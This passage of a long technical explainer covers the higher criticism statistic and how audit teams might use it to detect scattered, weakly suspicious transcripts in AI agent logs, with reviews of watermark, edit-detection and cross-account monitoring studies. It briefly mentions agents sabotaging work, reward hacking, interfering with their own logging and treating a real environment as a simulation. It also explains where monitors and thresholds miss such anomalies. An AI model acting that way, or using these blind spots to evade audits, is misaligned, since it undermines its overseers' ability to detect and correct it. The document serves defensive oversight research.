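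The Cauchy test may be more useful inside clusters than across the whole log. If one transcript in a cluster of ten has a p-value of 0.001 and the others are near 0.5, the cluster's combined p-value is about 0.01. If seven have a p-value of 0.001, it is about 0.0014. The team could then run higher criticism on the combined values without calibration clusters, as long as the clusters are independent. The combined p-values are approximate, though, and small errors could add up over many clusters.

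### Simulating the correlated null

Cosmologists had a better option. The cosmic microwave background is radiation left over from when the universe was about 370,000 years old, and its temperature varies slightly across the sky. The simplest models of the early universe predict that these variations form a Gaussian field. If they do, the power spectrum, which describes how strongly the temperature varies at each angular scale, determines all the correlations between points on the sky.

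In *Higher Criticism Statistic*, Cayón, Jin and Treaster tested this prediction on first-year data from the WMAP satellite. They simulated 5,000 Gaussian skies with the best-fitting power spectrum, added the instrument's blurring and noise, and left out the same region around our galaxy as in the real map. They then filtered every map with wavelets, which pick out features of a chosen size, and computed higher criticism at fifteen sizes. The pixels were strongly correlated in both the real and simulated maps, so the statistic needed no correction.

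At a scale of five degrees, the real sky scored higher than 99.46% of the simulated ones. Cayón and colleagues compared each pixel's contribution with the 99% limit and identified 490 pixels in a ring around an unusually cold patch known as the Cold Spot. When they removed those pixels, the rest of the map agreed with the Gaussian model. They could trace the excess because the pixels responsible were next to each other on the sky.

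The result is weaker than 99.46% suggests, because it was the most striking of fifteen scales. If the scales were independent, about 8% of Gaussian skies would give a result at least as extreme on one or more of them. Neighbouring scales give similar results, so the true figure is probably between 0.5% and 8%. *The non-Gaussian Cold Spot in the 3-year WMAP data* found the spot again at slightly higher confidence, and recalculated the significance of another of its tests to avoid relying on a choice made after seeing the data. Its analysis makes emission from our own galaxy an unlikely explanation. But the new data came from the same sky, so they couldn't show whether the spot was a chance feature of it.

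Cruz, Martínez-González and colleagues had already found the Cold Spot without higher criticism, by counting and measuring spots, in *Detection of a non-Gaussian Spot in WMAP*. Only about 0.2% of their 10,000 simulations contained a spot like it. *A comprehensive overview of the Cold Spot* (2010) describes higher criticism as better than the most extreme value because it also responds to moderate deviations. In the first-year data, though, both statistics exceeded 99.46% of simulations. The case is therefore better evidence for the calibration method than for the extra power of higher criticism.

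An audit team could copy that method if it had a simulator it trusted as much as the cosmologists trusted theirs. They had a physical theory that fixed the correlations once they had measured the power spectrum, and the satellite's operators had studied its noise in detail. No comparable theory predicts which tasks users will bring next month, how many runs will share a template or how a new phrase will affect the monitor. A team could ask a language model to write innocent transcripts, but their scores might cluster differently from those of real work, and the test could then raise an alarm only because the simulator was wrong.

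A statistical model fitted to past logs is more realistic. It might add random effects for account, template and week to the variation between individual transcripts, then generate thousands of clean logs. A company with thousands of templates could estimate fairly well how much templates differ. But only the weekly effect can shift the whole log, and each week provides just one observation of it. With twenty clean weeks, the estimate of its variance would have a standard error of about a third of the variance, and the team might have to start again after every change to the monitor.

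## What have tests on language-model text and transcripts found?

Cosmologists could simulate skies without anomalies because a physical theory fixed the correlations. In watermarked text, a secret key similarly gives researchers the exact distribution to expect when there is no anomaly, so they can test how higher criticism performs when that distribution is known. Tests on edited articles and chat logs have had to estimate the distribution, and their false alarm rates have been less reliable.

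### Watermarks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it gives every possible token. The Gumbel-max watermark, which Scott Aaronson proposed and OpenAI has implemented internally, ties this random choice to a secret key. The key and the preceding few tokens determine a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The model then tends to pick tokens with a high U, in a way that leaves each token's overall probability unchanged.

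Anyone with the key can recompute U for each token in a finished text and use 1 − U as a p-value. Human writers don't know the key, so the p-values of their tokens are uniform and the test needs no calibration set. In watermarked text the p-values tend to be small, especially for unpredictable tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 has a p-value of 0.1 or less about 65% of the time, compared with 11% for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 10% by chance.

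Editing removes the signal from the tokens it changes and from some of those that follow. The surviving watermarked tokens then correspond to the anomalous transcripts in an audit log, and all the other tokens to the innocent ones. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, analysed this problem with a version of the rare/weak model. In a text of n tokens, a share n^(−β) still carries the watermark. The signal's strength depends on how unpredictable the tokens are, which they measure as 1 minus the probability of the likeliest token and write as n^(−q). For very long texts, they proved that

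- the best possible test works when 2β + q is below 1,
- tests that add up a score for each token work only when β + q is below 1/2.

Higher criticism reaches the first boundary without knowing β or q. In a text of 10,000 tokens with β = 0.3, about 630 tokens carry the watermark. Ignoring constant factors, higher criticism can detect them if the unpredictability is above about 0.025, while a sum-based test needs it to be above about 0.16. If fewer than about √n tokens still carry the watermark, no test works. In the earlier model of transcripts, even five anomalies could be detectable if they were strong enough, but a single token can't supply that much evidence.

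Li and colleagues tested a family of statistics that includes higher criticism and, like HC+, leaves out the smallest p-values. Two small language models continued 1,000 news-like passages by 400 tokens each. On 5,000 human-written texts, tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 1% had actual rates between 0.6% and 1.4%.

The higher-criticism family had the clearest advantage over the sum tests when the model's choices were very predictable, which made the watermark weak. At the lowest randomness setting, the sum tests missed about 60% of unedited watermarked texts, while the best test in the family missed about 30%. Li and colleagues report this advantage for two tests related to higher criticism, but not for higher criticism itself. At a higher randomness setting, the best sum test did slightly better than the family on randomly edited texts.

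In a separate experiment with poems, higher criticism could still detect the watermark after 39% to 46% of the tokens were edited, depending on the task and the type of edit. Higher criticism had the best result in every case, but the strongest sum test was within 1.5 percentage points of it.

### Why did a simple sum win on short texts?

*Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for a different watermark. For each token, the method randomly divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and draws a random number between 0 and 1. In ordinary text, this number is uniformly distributed over that range whichever token appears. In watermarked text, it is uniform between 0 and the green list's total probability when the token is green, and between that probability and 1 when the token is red.

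The theoretical boundaries are the same as for the Gumbel-max watermark, so higher criticism should outperform the sum in long enough texts. Xie and colleagues compared the sum with HC+ on answers that Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, gave to 200 questions from each of two datasets. The table shows the share of watermarked answers each test detected at a 1% false alarm rate, before and after about a tenth of the tokens were randomly replaced.

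| Dataset and number of preceding tokens used | Average tokens scored | Sum, unedited | HC+, unedited | Sum, edited | HC+, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, 2 | 355 | 97.5% | 92% | 87% | 71% |
| FinQA, 4 | 370 | 95% | 91% | 83% | 62.5% |
| ELI5, 2 | 299 | 99% | 98% | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| ELI5, 4 | 329 | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 83% |

The sum performed best in every row, and by a wider margin after editing, even though editing makes the signal sparse. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to HC+'s long upper tail on clean data, which forces a high critical value.

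The shape of the signal also affects which test does better. Suppose that a fifth of 350 tokens carry the watermark and that the green list always has a probability of one half. The watermarked p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Few of them are very small, so the best threshold for counting is 0.5, where Tukey's score averages about 3.7, a little below the HC+ critical value of about 4. The sum averages only 3.2 standard deviations, but its critical value is 2.33, so it detects the watermark in about 80% of such texts. HC+ needs a higher critical value because it scans many thresholds, and here that increase outweighs the benefit of scanning.

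Higher criticism outperformed the sum test on longer simulated texts. Xie and colleagues increased the length from 100 to 100,000 tokens while making the signal sparser and weaker, so that it stayed on the sum test's theoretical boundary. The sum test's power remained near 30%, while higher criticism's rose towards 100%. The sum test usually did better up to about 1,000 tokens. Audit logs are normally much longer than that, but monitor scores have a different distribution, so these results don't establish the length at which higher criticism would overtake a sum test on transcripts.

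Repeated phrases cause dependence between tokens. If the same few tokens appear twice, the key produces the same numbers both times, so counting both would be like counting the same transcript twice. Xie and colleagues scored each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. Both groups also left the watermark off when the preceding tokens had already occurred in the text. On FinQA, this affected about 17% of tokens when the watermark used two preceding tokens and 4% when it used four. An audit team could remove exact copies in the same way, but two runs of the same task are rarely identical, and near-duplicates would still be correlated.

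### Human edits in AI-written articles

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2024) tested, without a key, whether a person had changed a few sentences in an article written by a language model. Each sentence corresponds to a transcript in an audit log, and the global null is that the model wrote every sentence.

A second language model scores each sentence by its log-perplexity, the average surprise per token in bits. Human sentences tend to score higher. The p-value of a sentence is the share of AI-written sentences of the same length with a log-perplexity at least as high. Length must match because models predict later tokens in a sentence more easily, which lowers the average for longer sentences. Kashtan and Kipnis excluded sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, which the method could not judge. They did not adjust for position,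 although the first sentence of a paragraph tends to score higher than the rest.

They combined the p-values using the variant of higher criticism that puts i/N under the square root, and scanned the smallest quarter of the p-values. If the test detected edits, they listed as a possible edit every sentence whose p-value was no larger than the one that gave the highest score. A reader can check these sentences first, but unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, this method does not limit the expected share of false positives among them.

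Neighbouring sentences are not independent, so Kashtan and Kipnis recommend taking the critical value from complete AI-written articles. They did this in an experiment where they inserted human sentences into machine-written news articles, scientific abstracts and Wikipedia introductions. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had some power when as few as 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article were replaced, and its power generally rose with more edits or longer articles.

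In a further experiment, the researchers inserted sentences from the real Wikipedia into about 1,000 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3.5, which averaged about 180 sentences each. Higher criticism classified articles as edited or unedited more accurately than the smallest p-value did in every setting. It also beat a classifier trained on a numerical summary of each whole article, which supports the idea that a single summary of a long text can hide a few unusual sentences. The comparison did not include Fisher's method, so it doesn't show whether higher criticism beats a sum-based test on this task.

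The most realistic test used only 18 biographies by ChatGPT, each with 51 to 80 sentences. A human editor rewrote, added or removed sentences in them. The editor wrote or rewrote between 10% and 29% of the sentences in each edited article. The table shows how many articles produced an alarm at the 5% level, with critical values from simulations that assumed independent, uniform p-values.

| Model used to score sentences | Edited articles with an alarm | Unedited articles with an alarm |
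|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Each edited article scored higher than its unedited version, but a real investigator would have only one version. Scoring with Phi-2 detected twice as many edits as scoring with GPT-2. Phi-2 produced three false alarms when 0.9 were expected, although a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more about 6% of the time.

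The lack of false alarms with GPT-2 is less reassuring than it seems, because six of the 18 unedited articles had scores in the lowest 5% of the simulated range, where we would expect about one. The most likely reason is that some articles are more predictable overall than others, which made the sentence p-values too large in some of them. P-values that are too large would also have hidden real edits.

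The Bonferroni correction detected nothing in any of these articles, and it had almost no chance of doing so. For an article of 60 sentences, it requires a p-value of about 0.0008 or less, but Kashtan and Kipnis had only about 100 calibration sentences for most sentence lengths, so the smallest possible p-value was usually around 0.01. Higher criticism could still work because it counted several fairly small p-values, and their variant gives little weight to the smallest one.

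They also argue that the model that wrote a text may be a poor choice for scoring it. A good scorer should assign much higher log-perplexity to human edits than to machine-written sentences. If the writing model has learned to imitate people closely, it will assign fairly low log-perplexity to both. The argument is informal. GPT-2, Phi-2 and the models that wrote the articles are also far weaker than today's models, so the size of the gap in log-perplexity may be quite different now.

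### Higher criticism on chat logs

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found one published use of higher criticism on AI chat logs, as a baseline in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Company documents and other publications may contain more. No experiment in that search applied the test to a set of p-values, one per transcript, as this kind of audit would.

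The experiment used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and gave each account one p-value per week. It inserted simulated campaigns, each with 50 accounts cooperating to copy the model, into the traffic of 24 test weeks. Higher criticism detected at most 1% of the campaigns and raised an alarm in 7.5% of cases without a campaign, compared with a nominal false alarm rate of 1%.

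The low detection rate is consistent with the theory, because each account in a campaign looked ordinary by itself, so the campaign added almost no small p-values for higher criticism to count. The evidence was in the similarity between accounts. The joint test mentioned earlier, which detects groups of accounts with unusually concentrated topics, caught 93% of the campaigns built from a set of maths questions, with false alarms in 0.7% of cases. In a separate experiment on queries to an image classifier, where a few accounts each sent many queries, higher criticism and single-account tests were sufficient.

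The false alarms are more worrying for an audit team. The thresholds came from whole past weeks, so they should have allowed for correlation within a week, but eight preceding weeks are too few to set a 1% threshold accurately. Traffic also changes over time. Thresholds fixed on early weeks produced alarms in 12% of later clean data instead of 1%, because later weeks contained more extreme individual users. The 7.5% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 test weeks, but several other tests also exceeded their nominal rate.

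More generally, the study found in October 2026 that ordinary users also coordinate, so any group detector needs a threshold above the most distinctive innocent group.

### Grouping similar transcripts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related evidence across accounts. They call it stateful because it remembers earlier transcripts when it judges a new request. It works as follows:

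1. A standard monitor scores each new request from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system adds it to the most similar existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. The cluster keeps its suspicious entries, without duplicates, in order of score.
4. If the sum of the k highest scores passes a threshold, and at least k earlier entries are suspicious enough, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to allow the request.

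The language model also reviews a request whose own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal. Most requests never reached this stage, so the delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues tested the system on 50 cyberattacks that were each split among several accounts. They mixed the attacks with harmless traffic from coding and web agents, and ran the evaluation five times with new samples of that traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The baseline was a standard monitor that used the same language model but read one context at a time.

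| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor had to refuse something in 4.3% of harmless conversations to catch 85% of attacks, while the standard monitor had to refuse something in 9.0%. At looser settings like these, the stateful monitor also tended to catch attacks earlier.

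The improvement is modest, and many false alarms remain. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% interrupts about 400 harmless ones. Attacks are probably much rarer than one in a hundred conversations in ordinary traffic, so an even larger share of refusals would affect innocent users.

The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the rule for sending clusters to review may be part of the reason. A large cluster is more likely to contain high scores by chance. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. A fixed threshold on the top k scores does not adjust for this, whereas higher criticism compares each count with the number expected in a collection of that size. The language model can still dismiss a large harmless cluster,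 but doing so takes another review.

### Accumulating capabilities

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) introduced a method of the same name in August. Experts list the components that a harmful project needs, such as the parts of a phishing operation, and a language model marks which ones appear in the assistant's output in each session. Magnet then combines the marks from all of a user's sessions and flags the user when the components found make up a set share of the list. It doesn't add up suspicion scores.

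Magnet counts each component once, however often it appears. Ten near-identical sessions therefore provide no more evidence than one, so clusters don't create the false surplus they can cause in a count. But Magnet also gives no weight to repetition when the repetition is itself suspicious.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. Another selected the 20 messages from a user's history that were most similar to descriptions of known attacks and judged them together. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. In the table, recall is the share of attacks that a detector flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were attacks.

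| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Most suspicious 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and its F1 score of 84.0%. The published percentages fit a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, which would mean Magnet caught 126 attacks and flagged six harmless cases. Reading across sessions clearly helped, but Magnet's lead over the simpler cross-session detector is only about five attacks.

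Six false alarms in 168 is a rate of 3.6%. If one user in a thousand were misusing the system, and the false alarm and miss rates stayed the same, only about 2% of flagged users would be misusing it. Isak and Dressman did not measure the false alarm rate on live traffic, and they took part of their harmless set from failed attack attempts, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Long histories could also cause trouble, because innocent users accumulate marks too and the marks never expire. Adding harmless sessions to attack histories barely reduced the detectors' accuracy. But if each session had a 1% chance of containing a particular component for an ordinary reason, a user with 200 sessions would have an 87% chance of acquiring that mark. Magnet doesn't compare a user's total with what an equally active innocent user would accumulate.

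The attack data covered only phishing and incendiary devices. Magnet recognises only projects that experts have already broken down into components, and it needs an identifier that connects a user's sessions.

### Scores, content and links

The three methods differ in what they use and what their alarms refer to.

| Method | Evidence combined | What links the transcripts | What an alarm refers to |
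|---|---|---|---|
| Higher criticism | One p-value per transcript | Membership of the same log | The whole log |
| Stateful monitor | Suspicion scores and text | Similar content | A request and related transcripts |
| Magnet | Components found in the output | The same user | A user and a list of components |

Content can reveal a pattern that individual scores miss. In a text example from *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025), the anomalous samples overlapped with the ordinary ones in a simple two-dimensional plot, but the paper's method separated them and identified expressions that occurred too often. Higher criticism doesn't use content, but it also needs no list of known attacks and no assumption about which transcripts belong together. It could therefore detect scattered problems that share nothing except slightly raised scores.

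The false alarm rates in these studies are not directly comparable. A 1% rate means one false alarm per hundred clean logs for higher criticism, but one refusal per hundred harmless conversations for the stateful monitor, or 272 refusals in a single log of 27,200 harmless conversations.

The data from Brown and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how well a count of flags would have worked on the same traffic. This assumes that the 272 harmful conversations came from the 50 attacks, and that the standard monitor flagged each with the same probability, independently of the others. To catch 75% of attacks in the smaller stream, the monitor would have to flag about 22% of harmful conversations, compared with 2.72% of harmless ones. That gives a surplus of about 54 flags and a score of about 6, enough for an HC+ alarm at the 1% level. In the larger stream, the 55% detection rate implies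 that the monitor flagged about 14% of harmful conversations. The surplus there is only about 33 flags, on top of about 400 expected by chance, for a score of about 1.7. Another threshold might do better, but at this one the count would miss the attacks in the larger stream, while the stateful monitor caught two-thirds of them.

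## How would an audit team run the test, and what would an alarm mean?

Audit teams have no standard procedure for running higher criticism on transcripts. The closest guide, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), covers log analysis in general. It recommends seven steps: define the purpose, prepare a database, explore the logs, refine the question, build a "scanner" (an automated method that looks for patterns in logs), validate it and use the results. It also warns against cherry-picking and advises comparing results with a baseline, but it doesn't describe a test for a surplus of weakly suspicious transcripts.

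### A proposed procedure

The steps below are a proposal, not an established practice. They combine methods from the statistical literature that researchers have mostly tested separately, on other kinds of data.

1. Write down in advance which transcripts the test will cover, the range of thresholds (for example, from 1/N to 0.1) and the false alarm rate. Leave out labelled red-team runs.
2. Remove empty runs, incomplete runs and exact copies.
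3. Assign each transcript to a cluster by template, account or task.
4. Score every transcript with one fixed version of the monitor, and rank the scores against a separate calibration set.
5. Compute HC+.
6. Compute HC+ in the same way for many clean batches, each as large as the log and made up of whole clusters. Compare the log's score with theirs.

The first step conflicts slightly with the advice to explore the logs before refining the question. A team that explores the log it is about to test may choose a threshold range or type of transcript because the surplus looks largest there. If it tries five independent analyses at the 5% level and reports the most striking one, it will raise an alarm on 23% of clean logs. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* warns about this kind of selection, and its method splits the data so that the choice of test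 does not bias the result. An audit team could explore last month's log and test this month's.

The second step can remove evidence, because an agent that interferes with its own logging might leave an incomplete run. The team should review the excluded runs separately. It must also apply the same exclusions to the calibration set and the clean batches.

### How many clean batches?

Finally, the team computes a p-value for the whole log by ranking its score among those of the clean batches, just as it ranked each transcript against the calibration set. Donoho and Jin used shuffled data the same way in the leukaemia study. With B clean batches, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so an alarm at the 1% level needs at least 99 batches. With exactly 99, the log must outscore all of them.

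Even 99 batches give only a rough critical value, because the highest of 99 clean scores varies a lot by chance. In about one case in twenty, it is so low that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 3%. With 999 batches and the tenth-highest score as the critical value, the actual rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten.

For a log of 10,000 transcripts, a team needs a million innocent transcripts to fill 99 separate batches and a calibration set, each the same size as the log. A team with fewer could make overlapping batches by drawing whole clusters at random from its clean weeks. These batches would keep the correlation within clusters, but they would average out any shift that affected a whole week, so the critical value could be too low.

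The log and the batches should share one calibration set. If that set contains too few high scores by chance, the batches' scores rise along with the log's, and the comparison stays fair. But if the monitor or the agents' work has changed since the clean period, the change affects only the log's score.

### Measuring false alarms and power

Yang and colleagues judged monitors by the share of harmless responses they flagged and the share of misbehaviour they missed. An audit team needs to know the same two error rates for whole logs.

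To measure the false alarm rate, the team runs the finished pipeline on batches from clean periods that it did not use to set the critical value. If 100 batches produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. It takes 299 batches without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

Ordinary validation of the monitor doesn't replace this check. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a scanner that looked for refusals labelled 99.0% of 400 samples correctly. But an average of only 0.4 in 400 innocent transcripts would have a p-value of 0.001 or less, so that sample size is too small to show whether the p-values are accurate at that threshold.

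To measure power, the team adds known anomalies to clean batches and counts the alarms, much as Donoho and Jin did when they replaced 1,000 of a million simulated scores. The team might add 10, 30, 100 or 300 anomalies at several strengths, either scattered or clustered. With 100 batches for each combination, a measured power of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

The simplest way to add an anomaly is to raise the score of an innocent transcript. This lets the team control its strength exactly, but it tests only the statistics. Writing synthetic transcripts and running them through the monitor tests the monitor too.

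Synthetic transcripts may be easier to detect than real ones, because someone who writes an example of sabotage starts from an idea of what sabotage looks like, and the monitor's prompt may describe the same idea. Dubois and colleagues recommend synthetic data for categories with few real examples, but they give no evidence that synthetic examples resemble real ones. They also report that language-model scanners are more promising for explicit signs of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) than for subtle ones.

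Real incidents can also have features that nobody thought to include, such as reasoning, in one of Anthropic's incidents, that described a real environment as a simulation. Edited copies of confirmed incidents would be more realistic, but a team may have only a few incidents to copy.

### Testing every week

A team that runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in the year (1 − 0.95^52).

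The Bonferroni correction can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at or below 5%. The team divides 5% by 52 and tests each week at about the 0.1% level. This works even if the weekly results are correlated. A team that tests four kinds of agent separately must divide by 208 instead.

The correction reduces power. For independent transcripts, the HC+ critical value rises from about 3.2 to about 5.0. In a log of 10,000, the surplus needed at the 0.001 threshold rises from about 10 transcripts to 16, so the invented log with a surplus of 14 would no longer raise an alarm. Each test would also need at least 1,039 clean batches.

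### What an alarm shows

An alarm means that the p-values do not fit the assumed null. The null assumes that every transcript is innocent, that the calibration set still represents innocent work, and that the clean batches vary as much as new logs do. Unless the alarm occurred by chance, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the team can't tell from the score which one.

Many alarms can be due to chance alone if real problems are rare. Suppose one log in 50 contains a problem, and the test has a power of 50% at the 1% level. Out of 5,000 logs, the test would flag 50 of the 100 with a problem and 49 of the 4,900 clean ones, so about half of all alarms would be false even if every assumption held.

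The table gives a check for each of the other main explanations.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Compute p-values for fresh innocent transcripts from the calibration period | Too many are small |
| Drift | Rescore old transcripts with the current monitor, and rerun old tasks with the current agents | Scores have risen |
| Clusters | Remove one cluster at a time and recompute HC+ | The alarm depends on one or two clusters |
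| Changed mix of users | Compare each group of users with its own past | No group has a surplus |
| Anomalies | Have people read the most suspicious transcripts alongside similar ones from a clean week | They find more problems in the current log |

A small group of new users can cause an alarm. Suppose security engineers begin using the agents and contribute 500 of the 10,000 transcripts in a log. If 2% of their innocent transcripts have p-values of 0.001 or less, they add about ten to the count of such p-values, roughly doubling it. New users have no past transcripts, so the team would have to compare them with people who do similar work.

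Even if an alarm depends on one template, or scores have risen on old tasks, the cause can still be real misconduct, so someone should read those runs before dismissing the alarm.

Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who label transcripts not know the scanner's verdicts or what result the researcher expects. In the invented log, readers could receive the 24 transcripts with p-values of 0.001 or less, mixed with 24 from a clean week that had equally low p-values. If they found eight problems in the first group and none in the second, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance, because a split that one-sided would occur about once in 500 times if problems were equally common in both.

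If the team finds neither an innocent explanation nor misconduct, it can test the next log at the single threshold where the first score peaked. Because the team chooses this threshold before seeing the new data, it doesn't need to correct for scanning many thresholds. For example, if the threshold is 0.001 and the transcripts are independent, 19 p-values at or below it in a log of 10,000 would raise an alarm at the 1% level. A full HC+ scan would require 23.

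### How many anomalies are there?

The position of the peak gives a first indication of what caused the alarm. A peak at a very small threshold suggests a few strong anomalies, while a peak at a large threshold suggests many weak ones or a shared shift.

*Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses* (Meinshausen and Rice, 2006) gives a lower bound on the number of anomalies. A search for small objects beyond Neptune motivated the work. Telescopes detect these objects when they briefly block a star's light. The search would involve about 100 billion tests a year, and the astronomers cared more about how many tests had found an object than about which ones had.

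With c as the higher criticism critical value, the bound is the largest value over all thresholds α of

(observed count − Nα − c√(Nα(1 − α))) / (1 − α)

At the 95% confidence level, the innocent count stays within c standard deviations of its expected value across the whole scan in at least 95% of clean logs. The method attributes any excess above that range to anomalies. It then divides by 1 − α because anomalies take up places in the log, leaving fewer innocent transcripts that could pass the threshold. The bound is above zero exactly when higher criticism with the same c and scan range raises an alarm.

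In the invented log, the surplus at the 0.001 threshold is 14 and the standard deviation is 3.16. With c = 3.2, the bound is 14 − 10.1, or 3.9, so the team can be 95% confident that the log contains at least four anomalies. At 99% confidence, the minimum falls to two.

The bound is low partly because it ignores anomalies that fall short of the threshold. If the anomalies are shifted by three standard deviations, only about 46% of them pass the 0.001 threshold, so a surplus of 14 suggests about 30 anomalies. Cai, Jin and Low (2007) use this idea to get a sharper bound in *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures*. They compare the surplus at neighbouring thresholds, which gives information about both the number of anomalies and their strength.

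Cai, Jin and Low's estimate approaches the true number of anomalies everywhere above the detection boundary, while Meinshausen and Rice's does so only when r exceeds 2β − 1. For 100 anomalies in a million entries, the anomalies' scores must be shifted by more than 2.15 standard deviations for the first estimate and 3.03 for the second. But the first requires the scores of ordinary entries to follow the normal curve, while the second needs only valid, independent p-values.

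P-values that share a calibration set are not independent, so neither guarantee applies to them directly. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* gives lower bounds that allow for this dependence. The bounds hold for every subset of the log at once, so a team could pick out a suspicious template during its review and still get a valid bound for that template's runs. They still require innocent runs to be exchangeable, which correlation within the template would violate.

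### Which transcripts are anomalous?

The team can rank transcripts by p-value and read from the top. The invented log would give reviewers the following:

| P-value | Transcripts to read | Expected by chance | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 101 | 90 | 11 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 395 | 400 | −5 |

More than half of the first group may be anomalous, compared with about one in nine of the second. The second group's surplus is only slightly larger than its standard deviation of 9.4, so those 101 transcripts may contain no anomalies.

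The transcripts at or below the peak are candidates, not confirmed anomalies. Donoho and Jin use a similar peak to choose genes for a classifier. In the lung cancer data, it selected 182 of 12,533 genes, and the classifier got all 149 test samples right. In the leukaemia data, it selected 54 of 3,571 genes, and the classifier got 33 of 34 right. But a classifier combines many genes, so it can still work when some are useless. In their theory, almost all the features above the best threshold are useless when r is below β/3. An audit team that accused someone on the basis of a single transcript could not accept so many errors.

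Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, show how much stronger the anomalies must be before scores can identify them individually. If r is below β, even the best list of suspects has about as many errors (missed anomalies plus false suspects) as there are anomalies, so an empty list would do about as well. If r is above β, a list can include most of the anomalies with comparatively few errors. A perfect list requires r to exceed (1 + √(1 − β))².

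For 100 anomalies in a million, β is 2/3, which gives these limits:

| Goal | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Detect that anomalies exist | 2.15 |
| Identify most of them | 4.29 |
| Identify all of them without error | 8.29 |

Identifying most of the anomalies therefore takes twice the strength needed to detect them. *Optimality of Graphlet Screening in High Dimensional Variable Selection* (2012) points out that Donoho and Jin's original diagram combined the last two goals in a single "estimable" region.

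Like the detection limits, these limits are optimistic for a real log. At a shift of 4.29, the cut-off with the fewest errors would flag about 50 of the 100 anomalies, along with nine innocent transcripts. At a shift of 3.0, where HC+ has roughly an even chance of raising an alarm at the 1% level, the cut-off with the fewest errors would flag only about six anomalies, along with two innocent transcripts.

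Reviewers can do better than these limits because they see the transcripts as well as the scores. But at a shift of 3.0, the 1,400 or so highest-scoring transcripts contain only half of the anomalies. Reading them would take 28 weeks at about 50 runs a week, the number that reach Anthropic's researchers.

### When there is no alarm

A log can contain anomalies even if the test raises no alarm. Cai and colleagues explain that no useful upper bound on the number of anomalies exists without further assumptions, because anomalous scores can be arbitrarily close to ordinary ones. A log in which every transcript is very slightly anomalous can be indistinguishable from a log with no anomalies.

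A test that raises no alarm can still be evidence against problems it would probably have detected. The table gives rough estimates for a log of 10,000 independent transcripts with normally distributed scores, tested with HC+ at the 5% level.

| Shift in anomalous scores, in standard deviations | Anomalies needed for a 90% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 470 |
| 2 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 |

If the test raises no alarm on this log, the log probably contains fewer than 30 anomalies with a shift of three standard deviations. It could still contain 100 with a shift of two. A real team should replace these figures with the power it measured by adding anomalies to clean batches, and report which kinds of anomaly it added.

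A problem that began before the clean period can also escape detection, because it affects the clean batches as well as the calibration set.
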